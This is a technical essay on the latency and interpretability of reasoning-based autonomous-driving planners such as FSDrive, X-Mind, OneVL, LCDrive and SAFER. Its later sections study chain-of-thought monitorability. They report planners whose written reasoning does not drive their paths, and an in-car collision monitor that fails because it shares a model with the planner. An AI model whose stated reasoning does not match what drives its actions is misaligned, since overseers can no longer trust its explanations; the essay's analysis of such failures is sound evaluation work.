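A planner has to keep replacing its trajectory as the scene changes. *Accelerating Structured Chain-of-Thought in Autonomous Vehicles* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual rate at ten or more decisions per second, which leaves about 100 milliseconds for each. Any text or images the model generates before the trajectory have to fit into that time.

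The cost of a delay is easy to work out:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop if it brakes firmly, at 5 metres per second squared. A delay of 0.1 seconds before braking adds 1 metre, and a delay of 1.5 seconds adds 15. NAVSIM scores don't reflect the delay, because the recorded scene doesn't advance until the planner produces its output.

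### Why drawing takes so long

A language model runs its whole network once for every token it generates. In each run, the graphics card spends much of its time fetching data from memory, so computing several tokens in one run takes barely longer than computing one. Gu and colleagues found that the delay grows with the number of sequential runs and hardly depends on the total number of tokens.

In one test, models that write 300 to 500 tokens of reasoning about the weather, lanes, traffic signs and other road users took between 8 and 15 seconds for the reasoning alone on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, slightly smaller than FSDrive's, took 13.2 seconds. FSDrive's frame has 384 tokens, so at the same pace it would take roughly 10 to 17 seconds to generate. Better software could shorten this considerably, but the target is a tenth of a second.

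One way to save time is to generate independent tokens together. FastDriveCoT, by Gu and colleagues, describes the weather and the traffic signs at the same time, since neither description depends on the other. This cut the reasoning time to between 2.2 and 4.6 seconds. PWM generates the tokens of each frame together, so its ten frames need about ten runs of the model instead of 280.

A diffusion model runs once for each refinement step, and the steps must happen in sequence. Each run also processes a whole stretch of video. In SimWAM, conditioning the trajectory on the future video roughly tripled the planning time, to about 1.5 seconds.

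### How fast is text?

Text reasoning has the same problem, and researchers have measured it more often. *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares its planner, Curious-VLA, with an earlier one, AutoVLA. *ColaVLA* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a planner that reasons in latent space with two that reason in text.

| Planner | Reasoning before the trajectory | Time per decision (s) | Hardware |
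|---|---|---|---|
| FastDriveCoT's 3-billion-parameter model | None | 5.11 | One A100 |
| Same model | Text, one token at a time | 18.24 | One A100 |
| Same model | Text, several parts at once | 8.42 | One A100 |
| OmniDrive | Text | 3.73 | One H20 |
| SOLVE-VLM | Text | 3.72 | One H20 |
| ColaVLA | Latents | 0.73 | One H20 |
| AutoVLA, waypoints written as text | Text in some scenes | 9.31 | Not stated |
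| AutoVLA, waypoints as action tokens | Text in some scenes | 3.95 | Not stated |
| Same, after reinforcement learning | Text in some scenes | 1.31 | Not stated |
| Curious-VLA | Text, about 100 words | 1.57 | Not stated |

The times come from different hardware and software, so only rows from the same study are comparable. None of these planners comes close to 100 milliseconds, even though the A100 and H20 are data-centre cards. In the AutoVLA rows, writing the waypoints as ordinary text instead of action tokens more than doubles the total time, so the reasoning is not the only slow part.

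Dinh and Khan (2026) observe in *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving* that most reasoning tokens are routine and follow from the car's recent path. Their system handles these tokens separately and leaves unexpected situations to the full model. This makes the reasoning step about four times faster than in the original planner, Alpamayo.

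Tang and colleagues note that other systems reason at length only in uncertain or dangerous scenes. This lowers the average delay, but the longest delays then come when the car has the least time to spare. Gu and colleagues suggest producing a quick trajectory alongside the full reasoning, so that the car has something to follow until the reasoning finishes, but they have not built this.

### A sketch instead of a camera view

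The Chinese carmaker XPeng presented its model in June 2026 in *X-Mind* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The model still uses a visual chain of thought, but it predicts a simple drawing of the road from above. Coloured rectangles mark the car and other road users, and lines mark the lanes and road edges. A panel in one corner shows the traffic light, and a cyan band shows the route. A bar in another corner shows the car's present speed in green, the remaining margin below the speed limit in white and any excess in red.

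The drawing leaves out texture that a planner doesn't need, and because its scale is fixed, distant pedestrians don't shrink as they do in a camera frame.

X-Mind uses a separate network, trained only on such sketches, to compress 12 future frames into 96 tokens, or 8 per frame. Twelve of FSDrive's frames would take 4,608 tokens. X-Mind's tokens are continuous latents, which a decoder can turn back into sketches.

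### Five refinement steps in one run

X-Mind generates the sketches by diffusion in a single pass through the network, rather than running the network again for each refinement step. It divides the layers of its language model into five blocks, and each block performs one step. The same pass also processes the camera and trajectory tokens.

During training, the sketch tokens that enter a block are again a mixture of noise, ε, and the true future, here the compressed sketch z₁:

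z_t = (1 − t) ε + t z₁

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the finished sketch. The levels are

t₀, …, t₅ = 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0

The first block receives the mixture at level 0, the second at 0.1, and the fifth at 0.7. Each block learns to predict the direction from the noise to the sketch, v = z₁ − ε. While driving, the model has no true sketch, so it starts from noise and moves a little further after each block:

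z_{k+1} = z_k + (t_{k+1} − t_k) v_k

Suppose one number in the latent starts at 0.8 and should end at 0.2, and every block correctly predicts a direction of −0.6. The five blocks cover 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 30% of the distance, so the number goes from 0.8 to 0.74, 0.68, 0.56, 0.38 and 0.2.

The trajectory tokens can attend to the sketch tokens in every block, so the plan develops as the sketch becomes clearer. A final planning network converts the result into acceleration and turning rate. The sketch that enters the last block is still 30% noise, so the final sketch is slightly sharper than any version the trajectory tokens received as input. Training also has the weakness described for FSDrive, because the mixtures contain the true future.

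### What the sketch contributes

XPeng has 280,000 hours of recorded driving and used an eighth of it for the experiments. The table combines results from three ablations. Errors are average distances from the recorded path over six seconds, presumably in metres, and times are relative to the model that generates nothing before the trajectory.

| What the model generates | Extra tokens | Relative time | FID | Sideways error | Forward error |
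|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.0 | n/a | 0.2399 | 1.2979 |
| Future image features | 3,584 | 22.0 | n/a | 0.2003 | 1.2456 |
| Future 3D reconstruction | 3,072 | 19.0 | n/a | 0.1964 | 1.2247 |
| Sketch of the present | not given | not given | 8.97 | 0.1866 | 1.2132 |
| One future sketch | not given | not given | 9.05 | 0.1840 | 1.2124 |
| 12 future sketches, one refinement step | 96 | 1.1 | 67.30 | 0.1783 | 1.1938 |
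| 12 future sketches, five steps | 96 | 1.1 | 9.59 | 0.1765 | 1.1849 |

The full model reduces the sideways error by 26% and the forward error by 9%, and takes only 10% longer than the model without sketches. But *X-Mind* gives neither the times in milliseconds nor the hardware, so readers can't tell whether the model meets the 100-millisecond budget. If the model without sketches takes 80 milliseconds, adding sketches would raise this to 88, and image features would raise it to 1,760. If it takes 300, the version with sketches would take 330, which is too slow.

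In XPeng's own results, sketching only the present scene provides 84% of the improvement in sideways error and 75% of the improvement in forward error. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning to organise the scene into a labelled map, with the forecast adding the rest. XPeng's researchers, however, conclude that the main advantage comes from predicting the future.

The sketches also contain information that the image features may lack, because the sketches' training labels mark the lanes, lights, route and road users. If the speed bar in each future sketch shows the car's speed at that moment, the sketch also contains part of the plan. So the comparison favours labelled sketches over unlabelled image features, but doesn't show that a view from above is better in itself. The researchers acknowledge that needing labels will make it harder to train on more data.

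Blurry predicted frames hardly reduce the planner's accuracy. With one refinement step instead of five, the frames are poor (FID 67.3), but path errors are only about 1% higher. The robot models Simple-WAM and GlanceWAM showed the same pattern. The four extra steps are mainly useful for people who want to look at the frames.

### X-Foresight and production cars

XPeng has a related model, X-Foresight, that jointly learns to forecast detailed video and control the car. According to *X-Mind*, the two models use the same procedure for preparing driving data. The paper's brief description of X-Foresight doesn't specify whether it generates video while driving or how long generation takes. A third XPeng model, X-World, generates multi-camera video for simulation.

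XPeng describes X-Mind as a practical system that runs on vehicle computers with limited resources, but it doesn't give the details needed to assess that claim, such as the chip, car model or number of vehicles. Its published experiments compare planned paths with recorded ones, so they don't show how customers' cars behave.

### Latents that a decoder can turn into pictures

Xiaomi, another Chinese carmaker, removes the picture from the planning step but keeps a way to recover one. *Xiaomi OneVL* (Lu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with six latent positions before the trajectory, four visual and two language (the project page gives 35 and 20). During training, one decoder predicts the camera frames 0.5 and 1.0 seconds ahead from the visual latents, and another reconstructs a written explanation from the language latents.

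OneVL uses neither decoder while driving. The latent positions are fixed placeholders, so the model can process all of them in the same pass as the camera image. Written reasoning has to be generated one word at a time, because each word depends on the ones before it.

On NAVSIM, Xiaomi's *OneVL* project page reports a PDMS of 88.84 at 4.46 seconds per decision. The same base model scores 88.29 in 6.58 seconds with written reasoning, and 87.47 in 4.49 seconds with no reasoning. The latents therefore add no measurable delay. But NAVSIM trajectories cover only 4 seconds, so on a real road the period OneVL had planned for would be over before the plan was ready.

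Nearly all of that time goes into writing out the waypoints token by token. Xiaomi also built a version in which a small network outputs the whole trajectory at once. It takes 0.24 seconds, or about four decisions per second, but it scores 86.83, lower than the slower model with no reasoning. Xiaomi doesn't name the hardware used for any of these times.

Lu and colleagues argue that earlier latent methods failed because they learned only from text, which leaves out how a scene moves. Three such methods score between 83.9 and 84.8 on the same base model, worse than using no reasoning. *LaST-VLA* (2026), which presents another driving model, similarly describes latent reasoning without supervision as efficient but unstable.

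OneVL's ablation only partly supports the argument about text. Without the visual decoder, its latents also learn only from text, but the model still scores 87.97, at least three points above the earlier methods. The training procedure must account for much of that difference. Lu and colleagues train the planner first, then the decoders, then everything together. Training everything together from the start lowers the score to 67.13. The visual decoder adds 0.87 points, a difference that retraining a planner can produce by chance.

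The model card for Xiaomi's *OneVL* includes a command that switches on the decoders, producing the explanation and up to 2,560 visual tokens for the future frames. Generating that many tokens for every decision would take far longer than planning does, so the command is for examining a decision afterwards.

A decoded frame may also contain things that the latents don't. The language decoder receives features of the current camera image as well as the latents, and the command has an option to give the visual decoder those features too. If a decoded frame shows a parked van, the van could have come from the current image, and the latents that influenced the plan might not represent it.

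### Latents that stay hidden

*GeoVLDrive* (2026) lists OneVL with two other models that reason in latents, LCDrive and ColaVLA. A person can see part of the reasoning in LCDrive and ColaVLA, but not a picture of the future.

Tan, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, designed LCDrive to consider two possible drives before choosing a path. For each drive, it proposes one second of movement, predicts the surroundings for that second, and continues for five seconds. The movement takes ten tokens per second and the surroundings take two, for a total of

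(10 + 2) × 5 × 2 = 120 tokens

The two latents for each second summarise the positions, sizes and speeds of up to 64 nearby road users. To create the training targets, the researchers recalculate these road users' recorded movements as seen from the car's proposed position. If the proposed path cuts in front of a cyclist, the target still shows the cyclist riding on as recorded. LCDrive compares paths, which most visual chains of thought don't do, but it has no examples of how other road users would respond to each path.

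Tan and colleagues say that LCDrive is faster than text reasoning, but they count tokens and report no times. LCDrive uses 120 reasoning tokens by default, while their text model averages 72. Smaller versions with 24 to 72 tokens also improved planning, but those experiments gave the model the true future latents, which a car cannot have while driving.

| Reasoning | Average path error (m) | Collisions within 5 s (%) | Off the road within 5 s (%) |
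|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.762 | 2.21 | 5.28 |
| Text | 1.650 | 0.91 | 3.01 |
| Latents | 1.668 | 1.59 | 3.54 |
| Latents, after reinforcement learning | 1.626 | 0.84 | 3.29 |

Latent reasoning clearly beats no reasoning. The comparison with text reasoning is harder to interpret, because the text model learned from over 100 times as much data but had no reinforcement learning in this experiment. Tan and colleagues write that LCDrive has a lower path error than the text model in every kind of scenario, but their table shows the text model with the lower error in 9 of the 15 kinds, including cut-ins and lane changes.

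A person can inspect LCDrive's two proposed drives, because they use the same movement tokens as the final trajectory. The model's predictions of the surroundings are latents, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no easy way to turn them into something readable. Their illustrations of its reasoning come from a version that received the true future positions of road users as input, and they show those positions rather than LCDrive's predictions.

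ColaVLA's latents represent possible manoeuvres. The model runs its network three times. After the first run, it keeps the 256 of about 1,200 visual tokens that seem most relevant. In the second, it scores a set of manoeuvres, such as cruising straight, turning left across traffic or braking hard. The third produces the whole trajectory at once. An engineer can see which manoeuvre the model chose, but no decoder could recover a future scene from the latents, since nothing in training requires them to contain one.

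On nuScenes, Peng and colleagues' planner is nearly as accurate as SOLVE-VLM, which takes five times as long. Its average L2 error is 0.30 metres and its collision rate is 0.23%, compared with 0.28 metres and 0.20% for SOLVE-VLM. In NeuroNCAP's staged encounters, the planner's collision rate is 36.8% in the paper's table but 42.5% in the text. Both are lower than the 44.9% for ImagiDrive, which plans with generated video, although the two systems differ in many other ways.

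### From visible to hidden

The table orders these designs by how much of the predicted future a person can see.

| Intermediate step | Example | What a person can see | When the picture is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera frame | FSDrive | The road ahead with lanes and boxes | The model generates it for every decision |
| Sketch | X-Mind | Road users, lanes, lights, route and speed from above | The model generates it for every decision as latents, which a decoder can draw |
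| Decodable latent | OneVL | Two future camera frames and a written explanation | On request, with the decoders normally off |
| Undecoded latent | LCDrive | Two proposed drives, without the predicted road users | Never |
| Undecoded latent | ColaVLA | The name of the chosen manoeuvre | Never |

Leaving the predicted frames undrawn doesn't guarantee a fast planner. OneVL's full version takes over four seconds because of how it writes out the trajectory, while X-Mind takes 10% longer to plan with a complete sketch than without one. A car could also keep a record without displaying a picture, by storing X-Mind's 96 tokens for each decision and drawing the sketch only when someone needs to investigate.

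## What can a person learn from the frames?

If FSDrive could plan ten times a second, an hour of its predicted frames would take up at most 24 megabytes, so a car could easily store them all. Their value depends on who looks at them and how much time that person has.

An engineer investigating a near miss can spend hours on one frame, rerun the model, and look up what the camera recorded next. A monitoring program in the car can check every frame but has to finish each check within about a tenth of a second. A passenger has a second or two at most, and a frame that shows the road half a second ahead is out of date before most people could react. A remote assistant, who helps from a control room when an automated car can't continue, usually starts after the car has stopped and could look through a few frames from just before it stopped.

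### What is in the picture

The difference between the current camera image and the imagined frame shows how far the model predicts the car will move and which way it will turn. The frame also shows which road users the model predicts will be present, and where. A frame predicted far enough ahead can show a traffic light changing, though half a second is rarely enough.

A predicted frame doesn't show why the planner chose an action. *CausalDriveBench* describes a car approaching a junction with a green light, a pedestrian beside the crosswalk and a parked vehicle on the right. The car keeps going because of the light. The pedestrian would matter only if they stepped into the road, and the parked vehicle doesn't matter at all. In a predicted frame, all three would look equally important. The frame also leaves out any paths the planner rejected, how likely the pictured future is, and everything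 outside the camera's view.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines legibility as whether a person can read and follow a model's reasoning, and coverage as whether that reasoning contains everything the model needed to reach its output. Imagined frames are legible but have poor coverage.

Legibility and coverage are both different from faithfulness. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) points out that a monitor only needs to detect some property from a model's outputs, and it may be able to do so even if those outputs didn't cause the decision. SimWAM's frames can therefore give an engineer a reason to look further, even though its planner doesn't use them. Both papers study language models, and no study appears to have measured the legibility or coverage of imagined frames.

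### A cyclist who disappears

If an engineer sees a cyclist in the camera image but not in the frame FSDrive generated for half a second later, the model may have failed to detect the cyclist, predicted that he would leave the view, or left him out because the frame is so small. He may also be missing by chance, since the model generates only one of many possible futures.

Geometry can rule out some of these explanations. The front camera in nuScenes sees about 0.63 metres to each side for every metre ahead. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and the cyclist is 8 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right. If he is standing still, he will be 3 metres ahead after half a second, where the view extends only 1.9 metres to the side, so he should not appear in the frame. If he is riding in the same direction at 5 metres per second, he will be 5.5 metres ahead, where the view extends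 3.5 metres, so he should still appear. He would be about 56 pixels tall in FSDrive's frame, too large for low resolution to explain his absence.

A cyclist who starts 40 metres ahead and rides at the same speed would be only 8 pixels tall, the height of one token's block, so the engineer would need other tests.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The frame is too coarse | The cyclist also vanishes when the engineer converts the next recorded camera image into tokens and back |
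| The model predicted that he would leave the view | A generated side view shows him, or he moves towards the edge in a sequence of closely spaced frames |
| He is missing by chance | He appears in most of 20 frames sampled from the same input |
| The model missed him | He is absent from nearly all the samples, and a small network trained to find cyclists in the model's image features fails to find him |

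Several of these tests require rerunning the model, so the car should store its camera images and the exact model version as well as the predicted frames. FSDrive can also answer questions about a scene, but a correct answer about the cyclist wouldn't show that the planner took him into account.

Even if the engineer knows why the cyclist is missing, finding out whether the cyclist's absence affected the path requires editing the frame, as described earlier.

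### Wrong forecast or wrong choice?

A log of imagined frames can help separate failures in which the model predicted the outcome correctly from failures in which its prediction was wrong. These can look the same if you only see the model's behavior. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a robot model that predicts video together with its actions, and shows what the model predicted each time it replanned. In one failed attempt at arranging blocks, the predicted video correctly showed the blocks ending up in the wrong order. In another failure, with an unfamiliar background and clutter, the predicted scene differed from what happened.

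These failures need different fixes. In the first run, the model's forecast was accurate but its actions were still wrong, so more training on video prediction would probably not help. In the other run, the forecast was poor, and more varied video might improve it. An engineer who saw only the robot's movements would have no direct way to tell the two failures apart.

A program could also raise an alarm when the predicted video shows a failure, as *MinD* (2025) proposes. In its examples, the video showed a robot's gripper stuck or misaligned before the real robot failed to pick up an object. But these are a handful of selected examples, with no count of how often the video predicted a failure that never happened. A car that kept stopping for false alarms would be unusable, so that count matters as much as the successes.

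### Turning a forecast into a sentence

Reading thousands of frames is slow, and many planners predict latents that a person can't view. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead turns predictions into short sentences, such as "The red light ahead turns green after 0.9 s." SAFER drives in simulation and receives an exact overhead map of the road, other road users and traffic lights rather than camera images. Its world model predicts the next 1.6 seconds as latents for each of 270 candidate manoeuvres, and the planner scores the results.

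A small additional network takes each predicted latent and outputs the state of the traffic light and whether a pedestrian or vehicle is in the way. A template then turns changes in these states into sentences. To test the readout, Qu and colleagues gave the world model recorded scenes and the actions the driver took next, then compared the network's output for 1.6 seconds ahead with the recording. As a baseline, they reused the network's output from the start.

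| State reported | Random scenes, predicted (%) | Random scenes, copied (%) | Scenes with a change, predicted (%) | Scenes with a change, copied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | 93.5 | 90.8 | 76.7 | 2.7 |
| Pedestrian near the path | 98.0 | 98.3 | 56.7 | 51.3 |
| Vehicle ahead | 94.8 | 95.0 | 49.3 | 30.0 |

In random scenes, where little changes in 1.6 seconds, predicting is about as accurate as copying. Scenes with a change are more informative, and in these the readout clearly predicts changes in traffic lights. This may be partly because the model received the driver's actions as input. If the driver sets off from a red light, the light is probably about to turn green. The training data weaken this clue because they include more than 10,000 cases of drivers running red lights.

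The result for pedestrians is much weaker. The 57% and 51% scores differ by only 8 scenes out of 150, which could easily be chance. The 51% is also odd, because copying a correct reading of the present should score zero when the state changes. The network must have misread the present in about half of these scenes, perhaps because many pedestrians were near the distance at which the labelling rule starts to count them. For vehicles, the readout beats copying but is still wrong half the time.

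The planner never uses this readout. Other networks score manoeuvres from the latents, so a sentence about a pedestrian in the readout doesn't show why the car braked. The researchers tested the readout on an early version of the world model and dropped it from later training, so its accuracy on the finished model is unknown.

### Reasons in words

Text reasoning can include information that a frame can't show. For example, a model can write that it is slowing down because a van hides the crosswalk, that it considered changing lanes, and that it isn't sure whether anyone is behind the van. But the model may write all this without using it to choose the path.

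*CausalDriveBench* tested 13 models, ten built for driving and three general vision-language models, on 7,285 questions about what influences a car's behaviour. The best model, a general one, answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Two language models also graded the written reasoning on a scale from 0 to 2. The lowest average, 0.54, was for stating the conditions a conclusion depends on. A reader would need those conditions to tell when the car would have acted differently.

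Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with error in the planned path (−0.1). UniDrive-VLA had the most accurate paths, with an average error of 0.68 metres, but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. With so few models, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5 would fit the data. The correlation also compares whole models, so it doesn't show whether a model's answer and path agree in the same scene.

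In a further test, the researchers asked models to plan under a hypothetical change, such as the light being red instead of green, and compared the results with 1,000 reference paths. Some models kept almost the same path, some swerved wildly, and some stopped regardless of the question. Only WiseAD changed its paths by a reasonable amount, and it answered just 39% of the questions correctly. The test is somewhat unfair to planners because the camera images still showed the original scene, and on the road a planner would usually be right to trust its cameras over a sentence.

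The most direct evidence comes from a single scene, in which the researchers replaced the models' reasoning with texts that called for contradictory behaviour. Alpamayo-1.5's planned path never changed, and OpenREAD's didn't change as long as the model had its camera images. One scene can't show how common this is, but the result agrees with the larger test of SimLingo described earlier, where plans often departed from the commentary.

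VLA-World predicts a frame and then writes an assessment of it, which Wang and colleagues say makes its decisions easier to interpret. The text can identify a pedestrian as the main risk while the frame shows where the pedestrian is, so a reader can check one against the other. If the text describes someone who isn't in the frame, the text, the frame or both are wrong. But even when they agree, the reader doesn't know whether either affected the path.

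### Checks that run in the car

A program can make similar comparisons for every decision. The simplest is to wait half a second and compare the predicted frame with the new camera image. A large difference suggests that the scene isn't developing as the model predicted.

Comparing the images pixel by pixel would miss many important errors. The pedestrian 30 metres away described earlier covers about 26 of the 24,576 pixels in FSDrive's frame, or 0.1%, so leaving that person out would hardly change the average difference. Comparing the positions of detected objects would work better. The check would also raise false alarms. A reasonable forecast can look wrong because a pedestrian who might have stepped out didn't, or because a new plan has since moved the car somewhere else.

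When a forecast differs from a camera image, the image may be wrong. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) uses this idea in the CARLA simulator, where the system ignores sensor readings that are too surprising given its world model's predictions. This helped driving systems cope with corrupted images. But accurate images can also be surprising, such as when a child runs into the road. Tang and colleagues recommend treating a conflict between perception, reasoning and the planned action as a reason to check each one, without assuming that any of them is correct.

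A program can also check whether the trajectory fits the frame. It estimates the camera's motion from the two images and compares it with the first part of the planned path. This doesn't require waiting, and it would catch a plan to turn left that came with a frame showing a right turn, but it can't detect an error that the frame and the path share. When PhysWAM wrongly predicted that a stopped minivan would drive ahead, the planned path suited the predicted scene, so the plan would have passed this check just before the collision.

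| Automatic check | A fault it could catch | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined frame against the next camera image | A cyclist who didn't move as predicted | A crash that the model predicted correctly, and any fault that causes harm within the first half second |
| Trajectory against the imagined frame | A path in a different direction from the pictured movement | A mistake in both, or a fault later in the path |
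| Road users now visible against the imagined frame | A cyclist who disappears without a reason | A person whom the object detector also misses |
| Search for a collision in the imagined future | A predicted crash that the planner ignored | A crash that the model didn't predict |

SAFER shows that a search for predicted collisions can fail badly when the planner and the monitor share a model. One of SAFER's networks estimates the collision risk of each candidate manoeuvre. On recorded collisions from its training data, the network estimated a risk above 50% in at least 95% of cases during the final second before impact. It raised no false alarms in 4,500 decisions without a collision.

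In 228 test drives with the finished system, the car had 68 collisions while moving. The network put the risk of the chosen plan above 50% in only about three of them. The planner avoids any manoeuvre the network rates as dangerous, so most of the remaining collisions are ones the network failed to predict. A lower threshold would catch more, since the estimated risk was usually a little higher before a collision than in safe driving, but the median estimate stayed below 2% until impact.

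This is a good reason to give the monitor its own model. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey mostly about robots, describes Check-VLA, which checks planned actions against a separately trained world model that stays fixed during use. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) train a detector on successful and failed robot attempts, then predict how a proposed action will change the detector's assessment of the situation. They report a good balance between accuracy and early warning. Neither method needs to generate images. Adapting *ReAP* to cars would require many recorded failures, which are scarce outside simulators.

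Any monitor that reads frames or latents should also have to outperform a simpler one that uses only the car's own motion and planned path. Those two inputs can reveal some risks without the imagined frame, such as a fast car heading into a sharp bend. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a planner's internal representations help to predict failures when the monitor already has both inputs.

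### Passengers and remote operators

In a survey of 30 people for *What's Happening* (2025), 27 said they would trust an automated car more if it could explain its actions. One respondent gave the example of a car that turned left to avoid a parked car. A predicted frame could show the parked car and the automated car's new position, but not that the automated car turned because of the parked car.

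The experiments closest to showing people imagined frames use simpler graphics. In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) ran two online studies in which people watched videos with predicted paths drawn over the road. The first, with 280 participants, used a simulation to compare ways of showing uncertainty, and colour worked best. The second, with 238, used video of a real drive and the output of real prediction software. Showing the car's own planned path increased trust, and showing other vehicles' predicted paths made people feel safer.

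Other results are less favourable. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) found that people rated displays of predictions worse than displays of what the car had detected or planned. The results also suggested that people trusted automated cars too much. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites a study in which showing other road users' predicted paths increased mental effort. It also notes that telling people how uncertain the car was raised trust in one experiment and lowered it in another. People in the second experiment took control sooner, so lower trust isn't necessarily bad.

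Remote assistants have more time than passengers, but extra graphics may not help them either. In *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles*, Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues (2025) showed 114 people videos of seven situations in which an automated car had to stop and needed help. Depending on the group, detected vehicles and pedestrians were boxed, coloured in, both or neither. People rated how well they understood and could predict the system, and all four groups averaged between 3.08 and 3.18 out of 5. Situation awareness and trust didn't differ significantly either. The participants weren't trained operators, and the graphics showed present objects rather than future ones, but FSDrive's frames use similar boxes.

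Someone who drives a car remotely could use generated frames to compensate for video delay. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a car moving at 10 metres per second is 3 metres ahead of where the video shows it. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026) tests whether general video models can predict the current view from the delayed one. The predicted frame replaces the camera image rather than explaining a plan, so if it leaves out a cyclist, the driver may steer into him.

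No published study appears to have shown people a planner's own imagined frames and measured what they learned. Such a study would need to measure more than trust in the car, because a realistic picture could be reassuring even if it was wrong. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) has a better design than one that measures only trust. Participants watched a car behave unusually and received either an explanation based on what the model had recognised or a sentence saying only that the car had learned from human drivers. They then rated how much they agreed with a false account of its behaviour.

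Researchers could test imagined frames in the same way by showing one group the frames the planner generated for that moment, another group frames from a different moment in the drive, and a third group none. They could then stop the video and ask what the car would do next. If people with the wrong frames trusted the car as much as people with the right ones, but predicted its behaviour no better than people with none, the frames would be giving them confidence in the car without helping them understand it.
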